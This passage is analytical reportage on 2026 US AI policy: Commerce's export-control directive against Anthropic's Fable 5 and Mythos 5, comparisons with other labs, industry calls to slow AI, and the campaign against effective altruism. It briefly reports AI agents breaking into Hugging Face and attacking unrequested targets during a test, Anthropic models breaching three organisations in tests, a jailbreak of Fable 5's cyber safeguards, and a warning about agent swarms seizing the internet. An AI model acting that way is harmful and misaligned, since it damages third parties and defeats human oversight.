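Trump signed a revised order on June 2. The leaked May draft was already voluntary, though Alberto, in *How Anthropic Courted Trump*, describes the revision as a retreat from formal government review to a voluntary commitment. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, identifies only two notable differences between the texts: the revised order cut the government's early access to a model from 90 days to 30 and added the commerce secretary to the officials to be consulted.

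Under the signed order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", whom officials help choose. Under Section 3(c), nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing. In *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, CSIS doubted that this would change much, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had already agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models.

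But the order also left every agency's existing legal powers in place. Ten days later Lutnick used one of them.

### From a phone call to a shutdown

Fable 5 used the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it. In the days after the launch, researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic.

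On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the cyber abilities of every leading company's models. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so commercial rivalry is an unlikely motive for his raising the finding.

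The next day officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the weakness or withdraw the models. Lutnick's formal directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any "'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), which republished a Bloomberg report. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Both models were offline by 10 p.m.

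The Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement, and Anthropic decided on the shutdown. In practice, the company had little choice, and officials had asked for Fable's removal before they sent the letter.

### The legal authority

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sends privately to tell one company that it needs an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

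Lutnick had to stretch both. The department had previously tried to control a model's weights, but never the model itself. It had also told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. A bill pending in Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests its sponsors think BIS lacks it. The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but Lutnick applied it to foreigners everywhere. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

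The lawyers at Mayer Brown accept that the fear of foreign intelligence services had a factual basis, given what these models could reportedly do. Lutnick withdrew the controls before the end of the month, so a court probably has little left to decide.

Four House members, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on June 18. They included Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, whose own AI bills take quite different approaches. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires before it controls an emerging technology. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). He said BIS needs approval from the State, Defense and Energy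 departments for a licence, but not for an is-informed letter. That is a sensible rule for emergencies, but the four members had asked about the process in the 2018 act, not the one for approving licences.

### What the evidence was

The public record has the least information on the most important point, what officials knew on June 12. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter did not specify the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. Kessler testified that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on an evaluation of the risks. When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body. No such evaluation is public, nor is any date that would show whether it came before the letter.

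Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models, and Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also write the demonstration code. If Anthropic is right, Lutnick was denying foreigners a capability they could already get from a Chinese model.

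Anthropic is defending its own product here, but it names the models, so CAISI could easily check the claim. Anthropic also claims that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, CAISI's view of the old safeguards is hard to reconcile with Kessler's testimony. However, Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. The two accounts cannot both be true, and outsiders cannot settle the question without Amazon's report.

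The government may have had a better reason for the suspension than the bypass. Some weeks before the launch, Anthropic gave officials a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, that would get access to Mythos, and the administration approved it. The company then told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan summarise. A source close to Anthropic said the AI company quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when asked. SK Telecom, which some reports named as the company, denied any link with China. The NSA was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

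A dispute over foreign customers explains two features of the letter that the jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) does not. Lutnick restricted Mythos 5 as well as Fable 5, although a hole in Fable's safeguards was irrelevant to a model that lacked most of them. He also relied on a rule about products reaching foreign intelligence services, which fits a dispute over foreign customers much better than one over a jailbreak. Such a dispute explains the 90-minute deadline less well.

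### The two accounts of what went wrong

That weekend, Sacks wrote on X that the administration had acted "reluctantly" and was surprised that Anthropic did not want to cooperate with "a reasonable safety request". Reece (2026), a blogger who quoted the post, notes that Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. Reece replied that the mistrust surely influenced the decision anyway, which seems likely. In another post, Sacks called the problem serious but easy to resolve.

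An unnamed senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding had led to the controls and that its behaviour had created a lack of trust. The official said the company had claimed that Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. A source close to Anthropic denied that there was a retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

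Anthropic called the affair a misunderstanding. It had spent weeks before the launch testing Fable's safeguards with the government and others. A person close to the company claimed that the government had approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. No public document confirms this, and Trump's order gave no agency an approval role. The same person said that Anthropic never refused to fix a fault, and that the first call was only a request to take Fable down, with no details.

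Both sides may well have been describing the same call honestly. Officials wanted urgency from a company that had spent two months publicly warning about this kind of model, and they heard objections. Anthropic heard a demand to withdraw a product without being told exactly what was wrong with it. Officials also reportedly insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model.

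Anthropic's critics could fairly point out that the company had asked that same month for the government to have the power to block dangerous releases. Anthropic replied that it wanted that power to come from a statute, with a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The reply has merit, because a published test would have told the company beforehand which weaknesses would stop a release.

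### How it ended

Talks in Washington reached an impasse on June 16. On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter allowing a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5. He wrote that Anthropic had "committed to work with the U.S. government on protocols and standards and releases", without elaborating, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, citing a new evaluation of the "diversion risks", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 became available again the next day.

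Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but caused the model to refuse harmless coding requests more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, staff to work beside its testers, and computing power for their research. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) warned that the terms of the settlement still deserved scrutiny.

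The settlement also changed what "voluntary" meant for every other developer. At the July hearing Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked how the government could make the next company come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the June order. Sacks had objected in May that voluntary review might turn into licensing, but within a month he was defending an actual licence requirement.

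### Power without published criteria

Suppose two developers release models with equally serious weaknesses and officials restrict only one model. If the government has published a threshold, anyone with access to the models can check whether they fall on different sides of it. Without a threshold, officials can attribute the difference to how much they trust each developer, how slowly one replied, who its customers are, or classified findings. Any of these might be the true reason, but officials would have no good way to prove it, so outsiders could not easily distinguish a fair decision from retaliation.

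Frazier and Rozenshtein support the order overall but make this point about it, warning that a classified test and a power to help choose "trusted partners" give officials "a lever to pick winners and losers". Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that the largest developers may prefer this arrangement, because a company confident of its access to the White House can gain more from officials' discretion than from a general law. It quotes the law firm A&O Shearman, which noted that the order has no criteria for trusted partners and advised companies to approach the agencies early. The advice is sound, but companies would need it much less if the criteria were public.

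Companies will therefore cultivate relationships with officials whether or not those officials have favourites. Kahn (2026) observes that Amodei had not done what technology executives usually do to please the administration. At the G7 summit in France on June 17, with Fable 5 still offline, Sam Altman of OpenAI sat next to Trump while Amodei sat across the room. Without a published standard, people have reason to wonder whether the seating was related to the export controls, although it does not prove that it was.

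There are good reasons to keep part of such a system secret. A public cyber test would help developers train their models to pass it, and it might give attackers ideas. But the government could keep the test questions secret and still publish who decides, how long they have, what a company may say in reply and how it can get a restriction lifted.

Some people who had wanted less regulation reached a similar conclusion. Constantin (2026) reports in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* that executives at frontier AI companies told Politico they considered the ad hoc controls more damaging than anything the Biden administration had proposed. Much of the industry had donated to Trump because he promised to leave AI alone. The complaint is anonymous and comes from interested parties, but it is hard to dispute on the facts, because the reporting duties in Biden's order could not take a product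 off the market in an evening. Executives who now ask for a formal framework may still want a very light one.

Gioino (2026) reported that the administration had finished the voluntary framework, which it discussed with AI companies on August 4. Senate Democrats were still attacking the administration's approach as "ad hoc" that day.

### How the government treated the other companies

The closest comparison is with OpenAI in the same month. On June 26, the day Lutnick first eased the controls, OpenAI announced that it was holding back the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and starting with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Anthropic had received an order with penalties attached. But OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company that argued with the government, and it only had to delay a model that was not yet on sale, whereas Anthropic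 had to withdraw a product from its customers.

In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations in misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). These incidents were more serious than the Fable 5 bypass, which led to no publicly known attack.

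Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI in early September, Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). He does not work for the administration and had long wanted stricter rules for AI developers, so his choice of target is weak evidence of how the White House treats OpenAI. On September 30, a day after Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide inquiry. The inquiry covers Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, so the disclosure cannot have prompted it.

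OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the hardest case for the administration to explain. On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached "Critical", the top level for cyber risk in the company's safety framework, and two days later it began the rollout. OpenAI limited the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

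Google and Meta are much less useful comparisons because there is no public record of a similar breach by either company's models. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30 with access initially restricted, and Zuckerberg said that month that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. Both were release decisions rather than security failures requiring a government response.

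| Company and event | Known harm | Known federal response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: bypass of Fable 5's safeguards, June | None | 90-minute ultimatum; licence requirement for 18 days |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.6 before release, June | None | Request to start with a small group of partners |
| OpenAI: break-in at Hugging Face, July | Intrusion into another company | Hawley's investigation; included in the FTC inquiry, which began earlier |
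| Anthropic: breaches during tests, disclosed in July | Intrusions into three organisations | Included in the FTC inquiry |
| OpenAI: Astra rated Critical, September | None from the rating itself | No public order; OpenAI set its own limits |
| Google: Gemini 4 Argon, September | None | No public order |
| Meta: delayed Muse model, reported in September | None | No public order |

Anthropic therefore received the harshest known measure for one of the least harmful events. This is evidence of unequal treatment, but ordinary differences between the cases could explain it. The voluntary framework was ten days old in June, but had been finished for a month when Astra came out. Astra's public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and no bypass comparable to Amazon's was public when OpenAI released it. Export controls would have been a strange response to the Hugging Face incident, where the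 problem was that a model escaped from a test, not that a foreigner used it. Anthropic's additions to the Mythos list also gave officials a particular reason to worry about its customers.

Anthropic's own breaches gave the administration a much better excuse to act than the Fable 5 bypass had, but there is no public sign that it used them against the company, which counts against the idea of a general campaign. No one has produced a statement about the export controls that resembles Hegseth's attack on Anthropic's "arrogance" during the Pentagon dispute. The senior official who spoke to Fox Business complained about how Anthropic had handled a security fault, not what it had said about policy. The case that the administration retaliated is therefore much weaker here than it was before Judge Lin.

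The claim that enforcement was selective is harder to assess because is-informed letters are private, so other developers may have received warnings that never leaked. The four House members had asked Lutnick whether he had sent equivalent letters to anyone else and whether his department had evaluated every company's models against the same standard. His answers would do more to settle the question than anything Sacks or Anthropic has said.

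## The 2026 appeals to slow AI and the campaign against effective altruism

Four weeks after Anthropic switched Fable 5 back on, more than a thousand employees of competing AI companies asked the US government to help develop a way to slow AI down. In September, Dario Amodei called for an actual slowdown, and the heads of three rival companies supported him within hours. Trump's allies responded mainly by attacking effective altruism (EA), a movement Amodei says he does not belong to. By the end of that month, he had signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House.

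### What the employees and Amodei asked for

The employees published their letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), on July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. It had 1,134 signatures at first, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and soon passed 1,200. The signatories wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They asked the government to support international work on technical and governance tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. They gave no examples, but one such tool might be a way for outsiders to check how much computing power a company is using to train a model.

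The prisoner's dilemma in the title of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains the calls for government involvement. Each company might prefer a general slowdown to a race, but each does best if it keeps racing while the others slow down. Without a way to check that the others have slowed down, they all keep racing.

The employees were not yet asking anyone to slow down. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* made this point at the time, as did *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger thezvi, who supports the request. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague, perhaps because of that summer's restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.

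The vagueness probably helped attract signatories as senior as Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. But the signatories wanted different things. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that companies must coordinate to slow the race, while John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to start designing mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei (2026) was much more direct: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His reasons were that AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their own successors, and that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers,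 and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers of later models from the weak ones available then. He believed that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk, because today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. His case for delay is better than most because he explains how the time would be used. But researchers will be able to learn even more from next year's models, so the same reasoning could justify putting the slowdown off again.

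He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check how it trains models as well as the finished product. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with the government's help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, if they can find a way to verify it.

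Amodei wrote that pacing would not mean halting training. He added that a coordinated slowdown would give the leading developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is close to what his critics accused him of wanting.

### Who joined him and who did not

Altman wrote that he agreed, that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks, and that the company would give evaluators the same access. Hassabis thought the essay pointed "towards the right path forward" and linked it to his own plan for a standards body. Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*.

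Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* cautioned that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Musk soon added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. This approach gives up most of what Amodei wanted. The Hugging Face break-in began inside a test, and automated AI research also happens inside the companies, so holding back releases would do little about either danger.

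Mark Zuckerberg did not join them and pointed to Meta's decision to delay a Muse model, though his chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had signed the July letter. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Microsoft's Satya Nadella continued to speak more hopefully about AI. A slower industry might buy fewer of Nvidia's chips.

President Trump quickly rejected an international slowdown, Forlini reported. He called the risk from AI a hoax and alleged that a conspiracy against data centers was helping only China, according to ABC Color's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026). Altman and Amodei still took their case to the UN Security Council later that month, where both said that no state or company could manage the risks alone.

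### The antitrust waiver

Amodei wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Any company may slow down on its own, but rivals that agree to slow down together risk violating the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, and a good motive may not be a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that the ban protected public safety.

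David Sacks, who accused Amodei and Altman of wanting a cartel, proposed relying on product liability instead. In the September 13 post that Townhall reproduces, he argued that both companies had good business reasons to slow down and needed no waiver, because they already faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their models enabled a damaging cyberattack and because customers avoid unpredictable models. He warned that demanding their preferred regulation as a condition of slowing down would "look like blackmail". Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, pointed out that Europe had already chosen this approach, with strict liability rules due to take effect on December 9.

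Liability gives companies a reason to be careful. In 2024, when Anthropic asked Scott Wiener to weaken SB 1047, it argued for liability rather than enforcement before harm occurs. But a lawsuit comes after the damage, and no company could pay for a catastrophe of the size Amodei described. Product liability law is also poorly suited to cases where a system the company has never sold causes the harm, as at Hugging Face.

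Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that in his personal opinion "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, because the regulation keeps newcomers out while the exemption lets the incumbents cooperate. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, objected to letting "a small group of commercially aligned companies" write the rules. Lawmakers had similar doubts, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

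OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, didn't see the need for an antitrust waiver. His company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks without one, and antitrust authorities had already said that companies may share information about cybersecurity. But Lehane and Amodei were probably talking about different things. It is usually legal to warn a competitor about a dangerous fault, but probably illegal for competitors to agree that neither will train a larger model before the summer. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes the waiver as permission to discuss joint limits of that kind.

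By September 20, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI for allegedly agreeing to slow AI development. They based their complaint on the companies' public statements, including Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver, according to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026). They allege that the slowdown could harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The case looks difficult to win because publicly supporting a slowdown is far from agreeing to carry one out, but it gave the companies another reason to want legal protection.

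In October the administration dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies as asking Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, while Amodei had asked for a narrow one. The difference matters because a waiver that covered only named dangers, expired after a year and let officials sit in on the talks would be much harder to abuse than a general licence to slow down.

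### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

Three days after Amodei's essay, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reported that top administration figures had begun to attack effective altruism. The Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael, who had written the Pentagon's case against Anthropic, called the movement's ideology "dangerous" and "pretty dystopian". *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described officials promoting AI online by casting effective altruists as the enemy. Pete Hegseth had already used this theme against Anthropic in February.

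The following week, the memo by Trump's political adviser began to circulate in the White House. *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) quotes its claim that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline". The adviser accused the movement of preferring "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families" and hypothetical future people over the living. He also brought up abortion, veganism, rights for digital minds and Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency founder and EA donor imprisoned for fraud.

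Most of this exaggerates something that people in the movement do believe. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose work inspired it, argued in 1972 that distance should not matter when we can save a life. That makes a foreigner's life worth as much as a citizen's, not more. Some effective altruists do worry about shrimp, but they can care about an animal's suffering without ranking it above a family's. The complaint about future people is fairer, since longtermism, a branch of the movement, treats humanity's long-run survival as a moral priority. But if the danger from AI is close, people can worry about it without being longtermists. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic that month, said that people building AI believed it could "kill us all by the end of the decade".

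The more serious criticism came from Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence contractor Palantir, whom ABC Color quotes comparing AI safety to Marxism-Leninism. He wrote that the communist vanguard claimed special knowledge of where history was going, that the new vanguard claims to know humanity's probable future, and that both conclude a few enlightened people must restrain everyone else for their own good.

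Sankar is right to be wary of experts who want power because of what they claim to foresee. But the employees asked an elected government to act, and whether their forecasts are any good is a separate question. An executive who insists on building the technology quickly is also relying on a forecast to make a choice for everyone else.

The political scientist Dave Karpf, who does not share the administration's politics, made a related argument in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objected to letting the industry police itself. Anthropic was winning the race that its chief executive wanted to slow, and was preparing to go public. Karpf concluded that people should take Amodei seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power. That conclusion supports passing a law, which the administration was trying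 to avoid.

Sacks gave the campaign its best-known label when he argued that organisations tied to effective altruism formed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushed for tougher regulation. The Daily Caller, a conservative outlet, used "The AI Doomsday Cartel", and the New York Post called the movement a "wacky cult", according to Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026).

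### Why the campaign singled out Amodei

Altman, Musk and Hassabis had all supported slowing down, so the appeal alone doesn't explain why the memo concentrated on Amodei. Sources told Curi and Caputo that Trump's surrogates found him an easy foil because of his politics and his focus on safety. Anthropic had already fallen out with the administration over the Pentagon contract and Fable 5. The White House and its allies thought the company employed too many Biden-era liberals. When some Anthropic staff asked months earlier about a meeting with the president, officials advised against it because "Dario's a little too weird" for Trump.

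Amodei also has unusually close personal ties to the movement. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2007, was once his roommate, according to The Standard's *Effective Altruism*. Karnofsky is married to Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, and works at the company. Bankman-Fried was an early investor in Anthropic. The adviser called these connections "The Anthropic knot".

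Amodei says he is not a member of the movement, and Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." Both statements may be true, but rejecting a label doesn't address the relationships that the memo was about. The company would have been more convincing if it had described the ties and explained why they did not decide its policies.

Ties to effective altruism cannot be the whole explanation. Musk warned for years that AI threatened humanity and helped found OpenAI as a safeguard, and the EA philosopher William MacAskill reportedly put him in touch with Bankman-Fried. Yet nobody in the administration made Musk the face of AI "doomerism". Amodei was a more convenient opponent than Musk, whose fortune and social media platform had helped Trump. It was also easier to attack one company as an eccentric cult than to explain why most leading developers wanted to slow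 down.

### From congressional fellows to the Stanford Review

The argument about money began before the memo. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was funding AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through a nonprofit called the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Scientific societies have funded congressional fellows for decades, but AI policy was new in 2023 and few congressional staff knew much about it. A donor with strong views on AI risk could therefore gain unusual influence by supplying some of the people who did.

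Open Philanthropy later renamed itself Coefficient Giving. In October 2026 The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper at Stanford, made a much larger claim. It alleged a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to use the letter, the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation to win support for a government-imposed slowdown. Its evidence is uneven and mostly concerns whom people had worked for, dated or taken money from.

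The first claim concerns the AI bills that Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. The Review notes that Anthropic ranks second among the contributors to Lieu's campaign and first among Obernolte's. Federal law bars companies from giving directly to candidates, so such rankings normally combine donations from employees and from a company's political committee. They may well show whom Anthropic's staff like. But Obernolte had released his draft in June, so he was not reacting to an incident in July. Lieu was openly reacting to it, and the hacking incident is enough to explain why he introduced a bill about hacking.

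The Review then misdescribes the July letter. It says 1,300 signatories called on the government to slow AI down. About 1,130 people had signed at the launch, and they asked for the means to slow AI later. The Review is right that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, supported the letter, but the organisers had disclosed that themselves.

The Review links Guidelight to effective altruism through the careers of its leaders, Page Hedley and Steven Adler. Hedley had an account on the movement's online forum from 2015 and spoke at one of its conferences the next year, so his interest is real. The Review adds that from 2024 to 2025 he was a director at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's foundation. That foundation collapsed with Bankman-Fried's company in November 2022, more than a year before Hedley joined Longview. Adler once worked for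 the Roots of Progress Institute, but the institute promotes technological progress, so his job there is weak evidence of a plot to slow it down. His donation in April to a political committee funded mainly by Anthropic is better evidence, but it shows only that he shares some of the committee's aims.

Encode takes money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute. The Review describes Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as the founder and leader of both, but he co-founded the institute with several others, and the physicist Max Tegmark has long been its president. Tallinn's money may well have helped Encode organise the letter, but it does not explain why OpenAI's chief scientist signed it a year after OpenAI had subpoenaed Encode.

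The Review's third target is the investigation of the break-in, published on August 26 by METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research. Here the connections to effective altruism are closer. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, started an effective altruism society in Exeter. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, used to work at Coefficient Giving, which funds Redwood. The Review also mentions that Redwood's founder used to date Caroline Ellison, who went to prison over the collapse of Bankman-Fried's company, but that relationship is irrelevant to the investigation. OpenAI chose both organisations to examine its own agents, and the Review identifies no errors in their 91-page report.

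The best evidence of coordination concerns Coxon's resignation. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he posted his explanation on X. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, yet three accounts reposted him within 15 minutes, including those of Encode's lawyer Nathan Calvin and Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote a well-known forecast of AI catastrophe. It is much more likely that someone told them in advance than that they found him through the interview.

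Coxon probably had help with publicity, as people who resign in protest often do, but that does not show that anyone arranged his resignation on Anthropic's behalf. He accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", and it would be strange for Anthropic to organise such an accusation a few months before selling its shares.

The Review's last point is that Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed Amodei's essay within hours. They probably did so because the companies had been discussing the subject for weeks, as Altman and Lehane had already said. The companies did coordinate, but they are competitors who admitted it, and the antitrust suit is a better place to examine that coordination than the social history of effective altruism.

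The Review's method could also be used to implicate Palantir in the newspaper's own investigation. Peter Thiel co-founded the newspaper as a student in 1987 and later co-founded Palantir, where Sankar works, but this does not show that Palantir arranged the investigation. A shared donor or an old job is a reason to look for messages, instructions or conditions on a grant, and the Review did not produce any that connect the events of the summer.

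### Where the critics have a point

Funding for AI safety research is concentrated. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). An organisation that depends on one donor can hardly ignore what that donor thinks is important, even if the donor never interferes. Researchers who doubt that advanced AI is dangerous may find it harder to get paid for studying it, so agreement among safety nonprofits is weaker evidence of that danger than it would be if they had many unrelated funders.

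Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic. His former foundation funds an organisation that has investigated Anthropic's closest competitor. There may be nothing wrong with the investigation, but any reader would want to know about the connection. Safety groups should disclose such ties at the front of their reports rather than leave them for hostile newspapers to find.

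The problem could get worse. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public. Stan concludes that independent scrutiny of AI companies will increasingly depend on how much those companies are worth. Evaluators in that position might be too lenient with the developers, which is the opposite of what Sacks fears.

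Amodei's first step makes all this more important because it would put METR or a similar group inside every frontier company. He compared these evaluators to bank supervisors, but METR is a private nonprofit, whereas bank supervisors work for public authorities with legal powers and conflict-of-interest rules. Congress could fund evaluators directly or make developers pay into a common fund that none of them controls. Either option would address the complaint about donors better than abolishing the evaluators.

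### How the movement replied

Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP in November that some of the movement's ideas are "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them". He also said it would be false to equate effective altruism with AI safety, because global health and development had received much more of the movement's money for many years. This is a good answer to the memo's portrayal of the movement as caring more about machines than people, but it does little to answer the complaint about influence over AI policy, where a comparatively small sum can have a large effect.

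Others stressed that nobody is in charge. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who heads Giving What We Can, thought the lack of a leader was a good thing even if it meant that "sometimes the story doesn't get told". Shanil Wijesinghe, who attended the movement's October conference in New York, described it as based on values rather than identity. These descriptions probably fit the thousands of ordinary members who give away a tenth of their income, but a movement without a leader can still get most of its AI money from a few donors.

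Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher at the same conference, was at first put off by the movement's interest in AI but now thought he had been "totally wrong about it". He argued that nobody would take the risk seriously today without the people who started working on it early. That may overstate their role, since the break-in at Hugging Face would have worried people anyway, but without them far fewer people would have been ready to investigate it.

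### Did the campaign work?

Forlini describes the attacks on effective altruism as a way to discredit public worry about AI before it led to legislation. If that was the aim, the attacks did not seem to be working early on. She cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and writes that opposition to AI seemed to have grown since the campaign began.

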